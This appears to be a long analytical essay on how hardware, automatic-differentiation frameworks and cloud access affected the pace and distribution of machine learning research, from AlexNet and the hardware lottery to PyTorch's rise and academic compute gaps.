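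Software mattered more when researchers first ran a new kind of network on the hardware. Coates and colleagues wrote code for a sparsely connected layer that ran at 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then altered the network slightly, grouping its units into blocks that took input from the same part of the image, so that the card could process each block as an ordinary matrix multiplication. The main steps then ran at 700 to 890 billion operations a second, partly because the network had been changed to suit the chip.

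### AlexNet

AlexNet is the most likely candidate for a sudden jump in machine learning caused by a tool. In the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests, every team's program failed to include the right label among its five guesses for at least 25% of images. In 2012 AlexNet failed on 16.4%, or 15.3% with two extra networks first trained on a larger set of images. The runner-up failed on 26.2%.

Krizhevsky and colleagues don't report how long training would take on a conventional processor. At an assumed fifty-fold speedup per card, their five to six days on two graphics cards would have taken about a year and a half on one conventional processor, and they needed many such runs to settle the design. The result therefore depended on graphics processors, but they were not enough. Other groups had been training networks on them for seven years. The AlexNet team also had 1.2 million labelled images,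 from a collection that hadn't existed a few years earlier. They used a simpler rule for computing each unit's output, which in one test made a smaller network learn six times faster. They also used dropout, which switches off half the units at random in each training step, because the network memorised its training images without it.

*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tests whether AlexNet broke with earlier progress. It extends the past trend as a straight line and calculates how much later the line would have reached AlexNet's result. The best entries failed on 28.2% of images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points in a year. AlexNet failed on 16.4% a year later, a further drop of 9.4 points, or about four years of progress at the earlier rate. It therefore came about three years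 early.

A straight-line trend in the error rate is hard to justify, because going from 50% to 49% is much easier than from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, which gives four years, and with one divided by the error rate, which gives six. None of the three results exceeds ten years, the study's threshold for a large discontinuity.

AI Impacts acknowledges that its finding is weak because the contest had run only twice before. A straight line fits any two points, whatever the true trend, and a small change in either point alters the answer greatly. If the 2011 winner had failed on 26.8% of images instead of 25.8%, the third version of the calculation would have put AlexNet almost 12 years ahead, beyond the threshold. At 24.8%, it would have been about 3 years ahead. The jump could therefore have been anything from modest to very large,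 though even the official range of three to six years is a lot of progress for a single contest.

The size of the jump also doesn't show how much the graphics processors contributed, because they arrived together with the new data and training methods, and nobody entered the same network without them. Judging by the paper's comparisons, extra computation alone may have brought modest gains at this scale. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five, at five times the computation, lowered it to 16.4%. Most of the gap to the runner-up came from using a large neural network at all.

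### The hardware lottery

Graphics processors may therefore have mattered most by changing which methods people worked on. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had its main algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but processors of the time spent too long fetching numbers from memory to train networks with many layers. The approach looked like a failure for two decades, until graphics processors, which were designed for games, turned out to suit it.

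The digit classifiers are good evidence for this. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that nobody had published results for very large, plain networks partly because training one could take months. They then trained such networks with what they called an "ancient algorithm" and beat more elaborate methods that others had developed since. They also created extra training images by distorting the originals, but earlier record-holders had done the same. The main change was the amount of computation, which put the older method ahead of the newer ones.

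Measurements from 2009 show how a tool can favour one idea over another. Graphics processors made large, fully connected layers 73 times faster to train, but sparse coding only 5 to 15 times faster, so the speed of dense networks relative to sparse coding rose about fivefold or more. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the winning entry in the first ImageNet contest averaged six sparse-coding models, and two years later a neural network won. Graphics processors were only one of several reasons for that change.

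However, the lottery cannot explain the whole delay. At the pre-2010 doubling time of 21 months, computation took about ten years to grow fifty-fold. If someone had built a chip in 1990 with the same advantage over ordinary processors, neural networks might have succeeded about a decade sooner. They would still have had to wait for general improvements in chips and for a dataset of a million labeled photographs.

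Hooker concedes that it is difficult to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her recent example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects better when they are rotated. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on accelerators built for matrix multiplication. Capsule networks may be a good idea that the hardware held back, or they may not work well. Few people can afford the experiments that would settle the question, which is what we would expect if she is right, but it also makes her argument hard to test.

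The drawbacks of leaving the usual tools are easier to measure. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which Hooker co-wrote, tested about 65 functions from each of three frameworks on an Nvidia graphics processor and on a TPU, Google's accelerator. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed at least some of their tests, and more than four fifths of those that could be timed ran over ten times slower than on the graphics processor. These were short tests of single functions, so fixed start-up time may make the slowdown look larger than it would be in a real training run. With JAX, a framework that Google designed with TPUs in mind, only 3% of functions failed on the TPU and 2% on the graphics processor. Good software can evidently make it much easier to switch between chips.

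Suiting the hardware may also be more than luck. An idea that can use thousands of cores at once has an advantage over one that cannot, as long as cheap computation comes in that form. Chip designers also respond to research. Hooker describes them adding support for networks in which most parameters are zero, after many researchers had found that such networks work well. But a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so companies build for methods that already have many users. Researchers with an untested idea that runs badly on current chips must therefore first show its value on those chips.

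## Automatic differentiation and the cost of trying a new architecture

Until the 2010s, a researcher trying a new network usually had to work out and code its derivatives as well as code the network itself. Frameworks that computed derivatives automatically removed that extra work, which clearly made the task much faster for anyone inventing a new kind of layer. It is harder to establish whether researchers then tried more architectures, because nobody seems to have counted their attempts.

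### How reverse mode works

Training adjusts each parameter according to a derivative, which is how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. The full list of these derivatives is the gradient. Any program that computes an error consists of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, whose derivatives are known. Automatic differentiation combines these known derivatives to compute the gradient.

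Take f(x, y) = xy + sin x at x = 2 and y = 3. The computer first runs the calculation forwards and stores each result:

- a = xy = 6
- b = sin x = 0.909
- f = a + b = 6.909

It then goes back through the steps in reverse order and works out how strongly each quantity affects f:

- Because f = a + b, a small change in a or b changes f by the same amount, so both have a derivative of 1.
- Because b = sin x, a change in x changes b by cos x times as much. This contributes cos 2 = −0.416 to the derivative for x.
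- Because a = xy, a change in x changes a by y times as much, and the reverse holds for y. This contributes 3 to the derivative for x and 2 to the derivative for y.

Since x affects f by two routes, the derivative with respect to x is the sum of both contributions, 3 − 0.416 = 2.584. The derivative with respect to y is 2. Ordinary calculus gives the same answers from the formulas y + cos x and x.

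A single backward pass produced both derivatives, and one pass would also be enough for a million inputs, because it handles each operation only once. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports that computing a gradient always takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as a common figure. The method needs extra memory because the computer must keep intermediate results until the backward pass reaches them.

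Neural network researchers know this procedure as backpropagation. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation is the general version, which works on any program made of differentiable operations.

### Finite differences and derivation by hand

The simplest alternative is finite differences, which means changing one input slightly and running the function again. Raising x from 2 to 2.01 in the example raises f by 0.02579, which gives a slope of 2.579 instead of 2.584. A smaller change reduces this error but increases the rounding error.

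The larger problem with finite differences is speed. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains that they need n + 1 evaluations to estimate the gradient of a function with n inputs. With AlexNet's 60 million parameters, a single gradient would take almost 17 hours even at a thousandth of a second per evaluation, and training needs many thousands of gradients. Baydin and colleagues timed finite differences and reverse-mode automatic differentiation on a physics formula with 50 variables. Finite differences took 28.6 times as long as evaluating the formula itself, while reverse mode took 1.96 times as long.

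That comparison overstates the benefit of the frameworks, because researchers were already coding backpropagation by hand. A correct hand-coded gradient needs about the same arithmetic as an automatic one, so the frameworks saved labour and prevented mistakes but did little to reduce computation.

Deriving a gradient by hand is laborious for a layer such as batch normalisation, which rescales each example using the average and spread of the whole batch. A researcher has to trace how each input affects the outputs through the average, through the spread and directly through its own output. She then has to code the gradient, check it against finite differences and start again if she changes the layer. With automatic differentiation, she writes only the forward calculation. Baydin and colleagues describe manual derivation as slow and prone to error but give no timings, and there seem to be no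 records of how many hours it took.

Tools for automatic differentiation saved a great deal of labour, but they existed for about thirty years before most of the machine learning researchers who needed them adopted them. Seppo Linnainmaa published a description of reverse mode in 1970, and Bert Speelpenning wrote the first program to apply it automatically in 1980. As late as 2014, Baydin and Pearlmutter wrote in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* that machine learning practitioners made "scant use" of the available tools. Specialists in automatic differentiation and machine learning researchers had largely been unaware of each other's work.

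### What each framework removed

A few researchers had good tools much earlier. In 1988 Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun wrote SN, a neural network simulator with its own programming language. In *SN code*, Canziani and Bottou (2024) write that SN led to Torch and eventually to PyTorch. They got a later version of SN running on a modern laptop, and their example network takes about a dozen lines, excluding comments and display commands.

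Later frameworks brought this convenience to everyone else and extended it.

| Framework | Work it removed | Work that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Torch (2002) and Caffe (2014) | Coding derivatives for networks built from standard layers | Deriving and coding any new kind of layer |
| Theano (begun in 2008) | Deriving new layers made of existing operations; writing separate code for graphics processors | Loops of varying length; tracing errors |
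| TensorFlow (November 2015) | Much of the work of spreading a model over many machines or moving it to a phone | Loops and errors, as with Theano |
| PyTorch (begun in 2016, released in 2017) | Describing the whole network before running any of it | Fast code for unusual operations |
| JAX (2018) | Rewriting code for batches, for several chips or for higher derivatives | Fast code for unusual operations |

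The largest change for inventing architectures was the move from tools that supplied derivatives for whole layers to tools that supplied them for small operations. With Torch or Caffe, a researcher could rearrange existing layers because their derivatives were already coded, but still had to work out the derivatives of a new layer by hand. Theano stored derivatives for operations such as multiplication, so it could provide the gradient of anything a user built from them. Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016), in *Theano*, also describe how users could move a model from an ordinary processor to a graphics card by changing one setting, instead of writing CUDA code.

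JAX also added flexibility for training methods that need second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes. According to The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (2019), calculating these could be orders of magnitude slower with the other frameworks than with JAX. In *Bringing machine learning to every developer's toolbox* (2022), Moroney and Gordon announced that Google would develop TensorFlow for applied work alongside JAX for research.

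### Static and dynamic graphs

Every framework records which operations depend on which others in a computation graph, so that it can go through them backwards. Theano and the first version of TensorFlow used static graphs. The user described the whole calculation in advance, and the framework optimised it before running it on data. PyTorch, like the earlier Chainer, uses a dynamic graph. The framework runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it and adds it to the graph.

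The difference matters for a network that processes a sentence one word at a time, because it needs as many steps as there are words. A static graph with ten steps written out handles only ten-word sentences. Theano therefore had a special operation, Scan, which put the loop in a separate graph, and TensorFlow had a similar one. A PyTorch user writes an ordinary Python loop, and the graph can differ from one sentence to the next.

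Dynamic graphs also make errors easier to find. If a researcher multiplies two tables of numbers whose sizes don't match, PyTorch stops at that line, and she can pause the program there and print the values. Ba Alawi (2025) explains in *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* that in the first TensorFlow, the error often appeared only when the finished graph ran, with a message that pointed into the framework's internal code. Owen's interviewees said that coding and debugging took up most of their time, so easier debugging may have saved more hours than easier loops did.

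With a static graph, however, the framework can rearrange the whole calculation to run faster, and the result can run on a phone or server without Python. Companies value these advantages more than researchers do. Horace He, a student who had just interned on the PyTorch team, argued in The Gradient that a 10% faster program means nothing to a researcher but may save a company millions.

He also counted the papers at major conferences that mentioned each framework. He left out papers that mentioned both, and papers with authors from Google or Facebook, which developed the two frameworks.

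| Conference | PyTorch, 2018 | PyTorch, 2019 | TensorFlow, 2018 | TensorFlow, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 82 | 280 | 116 | 125 |
| NAACL (language) | 12 | 66 | 34 | 21 |
| ACL (language) | 26 | 103 | 34 | 33 |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 24 | 70 | 54 | 53 |
| ICML (machine learning) | 23 | 69 | 40 | 53 |
| Total | 167 | 588 | 278 | 285 |

PyTorch's share of these papers rose from 38% to 67% in a single year. Dynamic graphs cannot be the only reason, because TensorFlow made them the default in 2019 and still didn't win researchers back. By then most published code was in PyTorch, so anyone who wanted to build on a colleague's work had a reason to use it. Repeated changes to TensorFlow's commands had also annoyed its users.

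More recent figures put PyTorch further ahead, though they measure different things. Ba Alawi cites a count by Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code, in which about 80% of papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference that specified a framework used PyTorch. Meta (2025), which created PyTorch when it was called Facebook, claimed 70% of "AI research implementations" for it. JetBrains' *PyTorch vs. TensorFlow* (2026) gives 85% of deep learning papers at top conferences. Coursera's *Papers With Code* records that the website closed in July 2025, so its series will not continue. The PyTorch Foundation (2025) reported in December that Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library had moved fully to PyTorch by default in its fifth version.

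### A network from 1989, rebuilt in 2022

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described one of the first practical neural networks, which read handwritten postcodes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022, so the same small experiment can be used to compare old and new tools.

The original network had 9,760 parameters and trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. LeCun's group built it with SN, a simulator they first had to write themselves. In an interview quoted in Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*, LeCun recalled that people at the time had to code backpropagation in Fortran or C. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in an interview reproduced in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, remembers that as a student in 1981 he and his friends also had to build a network from scratch because there was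 nothing to download. They gave up after their first real problem had run for two days without success.

Karpathy wrote his version in PyTorch, which supplied the layers, the gradients and the rule for updating the parameters. The 1989 network had taken three days to train on a Sun workstation, while his took about 90 seconds on a laptop CPU, nearly 3,000 times faster. That speedup came almost entirely from better chips. He also tried a powerful GPU, but it was slower than the laptop because the network was so small.

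The original images have been lost, so Karpathy shrank similar ones from a later collection. He got 4.1% of the test images wrong, which only roughly matches the 5.0% from 1989. He then added newer methods one after another.

| Version | Error on test images | Passes over the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 design | 4.09% | 23 |
| With a newer measure of error (cross-entropy) | 4.38% | 23 |
| With a newer rule for updating parameters (AdamW) | 3.59% | 23 |
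| With images shifted by up to a pixel during training | 2.19% | 60 |
| With dropout and the simpler unit output that AlexNet used | 1.59% | 80 |

The newer methods cut the number of errors by about 60%, with the same images and a network of the same size. Each change takes a few lines in PyTorch. When the training set was also made about seven times as large, the error rate fell to 1.25%.

The five versions require 209 passes over the data in total, which would have taken about four weeks at the speed of 1989 and take about 14 minutes on the laptop. Suppose each of the four changes would have taken two days to derive and code by hand, and a framework cuts the total for all four to half a day. These are guesses, but they show how a framework and a faster computer interact. With neither, the project takes 35 days, 27 of running and eight of coding. A framework on the old workstation cuts this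 to 27.5 days, a speedup of only 1.3. The laptop without a framework cuts it to eight days, a speedup of about 4.4. With both, the project takes half a day, a speedup of about 70.

On these numbers, automatic differentiation was worth little to anyone with a slow computer, which may help explain why most machine learning researchers ignored it until graphics processors had shortened their runs. The arithmetic also leaves out most of the work. Karpathy knew in advance which methods to try, but the field had taken more than twenty years to find and test them. His afternoon of coding shows how easy it has become to use known ideas, and is a poor guide to the effort needed to find new ones.

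### Did researchers try more architectures?

One reason to expect faster progress is that more ideas become worth trying. Suppose a researcher can think of 20 versions of a layer. If each takes two days to derive, code and check, all 20 take 40 days, so she will probably try only the two or three that look best. If each takes an hour, she can code all 20 in less than three working days and, as with faster runs, has less need to guess which is best.

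Two influential designs of 2014 fit this account, since both came from the Montreal laboratory that developed Theano. They were attention, which lets a translation program give more weight to the relevant words of a sentence, and the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to detect the fakes. Al-Rfou and colleagues list Dzmitry Bahdanau and Ian Goodfellow, who led that work, as Theano developers. However, a laboratory with enough talent to write its own framework might well have produced these ideas without it.

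Many major advances, however, came without the newest frameworks. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image, date from the 1980s. The LSTM, long the standard network for text and speech, dates from 1997. In *Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2020), who co-invented the LSTM, traces many of the field's main ideas to his own laboratory in 1990 and 1991. Other researchers dispute parts of his account of who was first, but these dates are too early for the later frameworks to have played any role. AlexNet's creators wrote their own code for graphics processors in 2012. The transformer appeared in the year PyTorch was released, but the researchers who developed it used TensorFlow.

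These examples show that people could invent important architectures without a modern framework, but frameworks may still have increased the pace. If ten good designs appeared in twenty years without frameworks and ten more in the next five years with them, the rate would have quadrupled, even though the first ten needed no framework. The list of famous inventions is also biased towards ideas that seemed worth weeks of coding, because nobody can list the designs that researchers dropped in 1995 when the derivatives looked too tedious.

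Automatic differentiation may have reduced coding time less than the example of 20 layers suggests. One of Owen's interviewees spent a month on variants of a single component, long after every framework could supply gradients. Fitting a new component into a large existing program and getting it to train well takes time that automatic differentiation doesn't save.

To settle the question, someone would have to count every architecture that research groups tried, including failures, and record the hours each one took from idea to first working run, starting before the groups adopted a framework. Groups switched at different times, so one could compare early and late adopters over the same months, when both had access to similar chips and had read the same papers. If the early adopters began trying more designs soon after switching, and the late adopters did so only after their own switch, the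 framework would be the likely cause.

There appears to be no dataset showing how many architectures researchers tried before and after they adopted frameworks. Horace He's counts record which framework a paper mentioned but not how many designs were tried for it. Researchers have since catalogued the components used in about 56,000 public PyTorch projects, which could show how quickly new designs spread but not what people did before PyTorch. Old laboratory notebooks and private code archives might still contain some of the evidence. It is plausible that frameworks increased architectural experimentation, but without that evidence I would not estimate by how much.

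### Designs that the frameworks penalise

Frameworks also made some designs relatively slower to test. When a researcher runs a PyTorch or TensorFlow model, most of the arithmetic happens in kernels, which are routines that specialists have tuned for one operation on one type of chip. Nvidia's library of kernels for neural networks took thousands of hours of work. Designs built from matrix multiplications and convolutions benefit fully from this tuning, but a researcher who needs a different operation has to build it from many small kernels, each of which reads its numbers from memory and writes them back.

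Existing versions of capsule networks, for example, ran about 100 times slower on graphics processors than the best possible code would, according to research that The Gradient cites. At that rate, an experiment that should take a day takes more than three months. Paul Barham and Michael Isard, both at Google, argued in 2019 that reliance on large, inflexible kernels was holding back new research ideas in general. A researcher with an unusual design can write her own kernel, but the framework cannot trace the operations inside it, so she usually has to derive and code its gradient by hand, as researchers did before automatic differentiation.

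Portability tests by Mince and colleagues give some idea of how uneven the support is. When they moved PyTorch functions from a graphics processor to a TPU, the standard convolution took 1.5 times as long. A function that finds the sorted order of a list took about 6,000 times as long, rising from 0.16 milliseconds to almost a second. A network that sorts its inputs at every step would be impractical on the TPU, even if the design were otherwise good.

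Their results fit the narrowing argument less well in another respect. If developers supported common operations and neglected rare ones, the most popular functions should have failed least often. But 46% of PyTorch's 20 most used functions failed at least some tests on the TPU, about the same as the 44% for the whole sample. With TensorFlow on a graphics processor, the popular functions failed more often than the whole sample, at 33% against 22%. The study mainly measures the penalty for using an unusual combination of framework and chip, not the penalty for running an unusual network on the usual chip. The figure for capsule networks bears on the second penalty, but it is a single case.

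Compilers could reduce both penalties. A compiler reads the whole calculation and generates new kernels for it, instead of looking up a ready-made kernel for each operation. It often merges several steps so that the numbers stay on the chip. PyTorch gained a general compiler with version 2.0 in 2023. Mince and colleagues had tested version 1.12, so their results don't cover the compiler. The PyTorch Foundation lists improvements to compilers and hardware support across four releases in 2025. Futurum Group's *PyTorch Grows Up*, an analyst's account of the 2026 PyTorch conference, describes how the compiler can now adapt data layout to different chips, and claims that this lowers the cost of using several kinds of chip.

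That claim is about companies running models on mixed hardware, and neither source measures whether unusual architectures have become easier to test. Compilers probably help most with designs that resemble existing ones. FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature from 2024, generates fast kernels for many variants of attention from a few lines of Python, but it doesn't help with networks that don't use attention. No one seems to have published a repeat of Mince and colleagues' tests with a current version of PyTorch, or timings of a set of unusual architectures against carefully tuned code. Together, these would show how much of the penalty remains.

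## Cloud computing, free notebooks and access to accelerators

Before about 2010, a researcher who needed a chip to run her experiments had to buy one or wait her turn on a machine her institution owned. Cloud companies now rent out accelerators by the hour, and some lend them for free. Many more people can therefore train a neural network, but the largest experiments have grown so quickly that most researchers are further from being able to run them than before.

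### What renting changes

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed short stretches of training to calculate how long academics would need to train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Two desktop graphics cards costing about $4,000 would take more than 100 days. Four of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would take eight days but cost about $130,000.

Researchers can avoid that purchase by renting chips. The cloud company Nebius set its price for an H100 at $4.50 an hour from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, four H100s for eight days (768 chip-hours) would cost $3,456, less than the two slow cards. Eight chips would finish in four days for the same total, while a single chip would take 34 days and cost slightly more.

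Suppose the researcher wants to compare five versions of the model. Running them one after another on four rented chips takes 40 days, while running them all at once on 20 chips takes eight. The bill is $17,280 either way. If the project also needs 20 days of other work, the total falls from 60 days to 28, a research speedup of 2.1. This works only if she can plan all five versions in advance. If each version depends on the result of the one before, she has to run them in order and can save time only by spreading each run over more chips.

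Renting also means paying for every run, including tests of ideas that fail. If the laboratory owns the machine, another run costs little beyond electricity, so a researcher can try a doubtful idea whenever the machine is idle.

Owning hardware is cheaper than renting it for steady use. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a machine with eight A100s (the generation before the H100) cost less than $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. At Amazon's rate, $200,000 pays for about a year and a half of continuous use, so a laboratory that needs the machine for longer than that over the five years saves money by buying it, leaving aside electricity and staff. Most universities buy. Of the 50 academics who answered the group's survey, 85% had no budget for cloud computing. They shared their institution's machines instead, and one reported waiting two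 to three days for a chip to become available.

The cloud has also had shortages. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 hourly rentals had sold out for every type of GPU, and that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour across providers. A research leader at Nvidia told Fortune (2026) that even the company's own research teams cannot get all the chips they want. The calculation for Pythia-1B therefore assumes that 20 chips are available to rent on the day a researcher needs them.

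### What fits in a free notebook

Google's free Colab service lets anyone with a web browser write and run Python on a machine in a Google data centre, often with a GPU. The document that holds the code and its results is called a notebook. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine learning contests, offers much the same service. Both come with the common frameworks installed, so beginners don't have to set up a GPU themselves.

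Free allowances are small and change from time to time. In recent years a free Colab session has ended after at most about 12 hours, or sooner when demand was high, and Kaggle has usually allowed around 30 hours of GPU time a week. For longer runs, researchers have to save the state and resume in a new session. Credit programmes offer more, but researchers must apply and the grants run out. Through its TPU Research Cloud, for example, Google lends TPUs for a limited period and expects borrowers to share their results.

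Kaggle's allowance of thirty hours a week is enough to test a new layer on small images, study how a trained model works, or adapt an existing model to a new task, but not to train even a small language model from scratch. The smallest one that Khandelwal and colleagues tested has 160 million parameters and takes 41 days to train on a single RTX 3090, a powerful gaming card. That is 984 hours, or almost 33 weeks of the allowance, and the free chips are usually slower than an RTX 3090.

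### Some computation and frontier computation

More researchers can get enough computation to run experiments even while the computation needed to run experiments as large as the leading companies do becomes more concentrated.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected the hardware reported in 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. The median peak speed rose 14-fold, from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, or about the speed of four A100s. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, as Sevilla and colleagues found it did up to 2022, it grew about a thousandfold in those five years. In that case, the typical paper's compute fell further behind that of the largest runs despite much faster hardware, unless typical runs also became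 some 75 times longer.

Companies do most of the largest training runs. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that teams with no academic members accounted for about 81% of large-scale training in 2022. One project ran on the supercomputers of Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, but still had less than 1% of the computation used to train the largest industrial model.

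The gap matters for questions that require large experiments. With four chips, a researcher can show that a new layer helps a small model, but not that the gain survives in a model a thousand times larger. She may also be unable to check other people's explanations. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, in 2021, many researchers credited its success to its training objective, the rule by which it scores a match. Controlled experiments published in 2023 showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field settled on CLIP's approach too early because so few groups could afford to test the alternatives.

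### Who published after 2012

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to measure how the need for computation changed participation in AI research. It covers 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences, 10 on AI and 47 on other subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. It treats AlexNet's 2012 ImageNet result as a shock, an event that few people expected and that changed AI research but had little effect on the other subjects.

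To estimate its effect, they used generalised synthetic control to predict what the AI conferences would have looked like without it. This method finds the trends that the 47 other conferences share, measures how closely each AI conference followed those trends before 2012, and projects each one forward on that basis. The estimated effect is the actual number of papers from a group of institutions minus the projected number.

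A paper counts once for every group with at least one author on it. Because this gives each group full credit for a joint paper, Ahmed and Wahed repeated the calculation with credit divided among the authors. The table gives papers per conference per year, and university ranks come from the QS World University Rankings.

| Group | Average, all 57 conferences | Estimated change at AI conferences | Change with divided credit |
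|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 41.7 | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 large technology firms | 23.2 | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 66.9 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35.4 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32.1 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20.0 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22.2 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

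Much of the growth came from joint work. Firms published about 41 more papers per conference each year with universities, but only 8 more on their own. Of the joint papers, 26 involved a university in the top 50 and 4 involved one ranked 301–500. Large firms outside technology showed no change.

The negative figures mean that lower-ranked universities lost share: they published fewer papers than expected from their earlier record, given the size of each conference. AI conferences were growing fast, so these universities did not necessarily publish fewer papers than they had before 2012.

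Ahmed and Wahed's checks support the result. They found no effect for the large technology firms when they applied the method to software engineering conferences, or when they assumed that the shock had come in 2009. They also repeated the university estimates with 2011 rankings, in case success in AI had raised some universities' later rank, and got similar numbers. They acknowledge that the estimated gain is too large if firms moved researchers into AI from other subjects, because the 47 comparison conferences would then have lost papers.

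It is much less certain that computation caused firms to publish more AI papers. AlexNet's success also set off a rush to hire people and collect data. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count showing that large firms recruited 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Firms would probably have published more AI papers even if every university had had unlimited free GPUs.

One study tried to isolate the effect of computation by comparing each group's output with OpenAI's yearly estimates of the computation used in the best-known AI systems. After 2012, as those estimates grew, papers from firms rose steeply, papers from the top 50 universities rose slightly, and papers from lower-ranked universities fell. But the estimates give only one value per year for the whole field, so anything else that grew over those years, such as salaries or private datasets, would fit just as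 well.

Their analysis of abstracts from one large AI conference is more direct. Firms used more deep learning terms, while universities ranked 301–500 wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation. Either a shortage of chips or a shortage of staff who knew how to train neural networks would produce this pattern.

The lower-ranked universities lost ground even though Amazon had rented out GPUs since 2010, which in principle gave them access to the same kind of chip as everyone else. They might have lost more ground without rental, but the study has no comparison that could show this.

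### Academic access since 2022

More recently, much research on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for others to adapt, has used only a few GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of such papers at eight leading conferences rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Senior authors at universities produced 4,851 of the papers in the study, and those at companies produced 1,425. Academics could contribute so much partly because few projects built a model from scratch, with only about 13% of the papers dealing with initial training.

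These figures probably understate the hardware involved. Only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs were used. The group also surveyed authors, and in 46% of the 140 cases it could compare, the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated. Some authors had left out failed experiments.

Surveys differ on how much the shortage limits research. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 57% of respondents said they had been unable to run experiments for lack of computation. Fifteen people, under 7% of those who reported how many GPUs they could use, had access to 86% of the GPUs reported. However, when CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, more of them named talent than computation as a limit on which projects they took on. Academics and people in industry gave similar answers.

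A professor may have had to drop an experiment last year for lack of computing power and still consider the lack of a skilled student a bigger problem. Researchers also plan around the machines they have, so someone who never considers training a large model may not report that she lacks the chips for it.

Governments have begun to supply computation directly. The US National Science Foundation started the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers free access to computers, data and models from public agencies and companies, and has supported more than 800 projects. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide for staff at one university, recommends it for unusual accelerators, for credits to use commercial models, and for training jobs that need hundreds of GPUs. Newcomers can test their code on a small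 allocation before they write a full proposal.

The NAIRR pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF is making it a permanent part of the agency's research infrastructure. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will run the NAIRR operations centre with a five-year, $35 million award. A bill to establish NAIRR in law is back before the Senate, according to MeriTalk.

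The award pays for coordination and support, while partners provide most of the machines. Even if all $35 million went on H100s at $4.50 an hour, it would run only about 180 of them for the five years. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000. A programme of this size can give many groups some computation, but not enough to train frontier models. Other countries may come closer. In 2024, a Swiss researcher told Khandelwal and colleagues to expect a shared system for the country's universities, and Khandelwal's group confirmed that it would have 10,000 H100s.

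### Does more computation produce better papers?

Papers that use more hardware are cited somewhat more on average. Chen and colleagues ranked papers by the peak speed of their largest reported set of GPUs. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth had 84–90% of the total hardware but only 27–32% of the citations. About 14.5% of the papers in that top fifth were in the most-cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the rest.

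Some of that advantage comes from popular topics and large teams. After adjusting for topic, conference, year, team size and number of institutions, Chen and colleagues found that papers that used ten times as much hardware ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. With a different method of ranking citations, the difference was only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Hardware explained less than half a percentage point of the variation between papers. There is less evidence on rejected papers, because only one of the eight conferences in the study by Hao and colleagues releases them. Rejected papers at that conference had used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the range of GPU counts in the two groups overlapped almost completely.

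Neither study shows what would happen if someone gave a researcher more chips. Strong groups attract both money and citations, which would make hardware look more useful than it is. Other errors make it look less useful. Peak speed is a poor measure of computation, since eight GPUs may run for an hour or a month, and such noise usually weakens a measured correlation. Authors who use a commercial model over the internet may report no GPUs, although the model runs on thousands. The largest omission is the papers that were never written because researchers could not afford the experiments.

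Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. A group may receive thousands of them for training the best model of the year without having found a better method, and a careful small experiment that saves other researchers computation may receive few.

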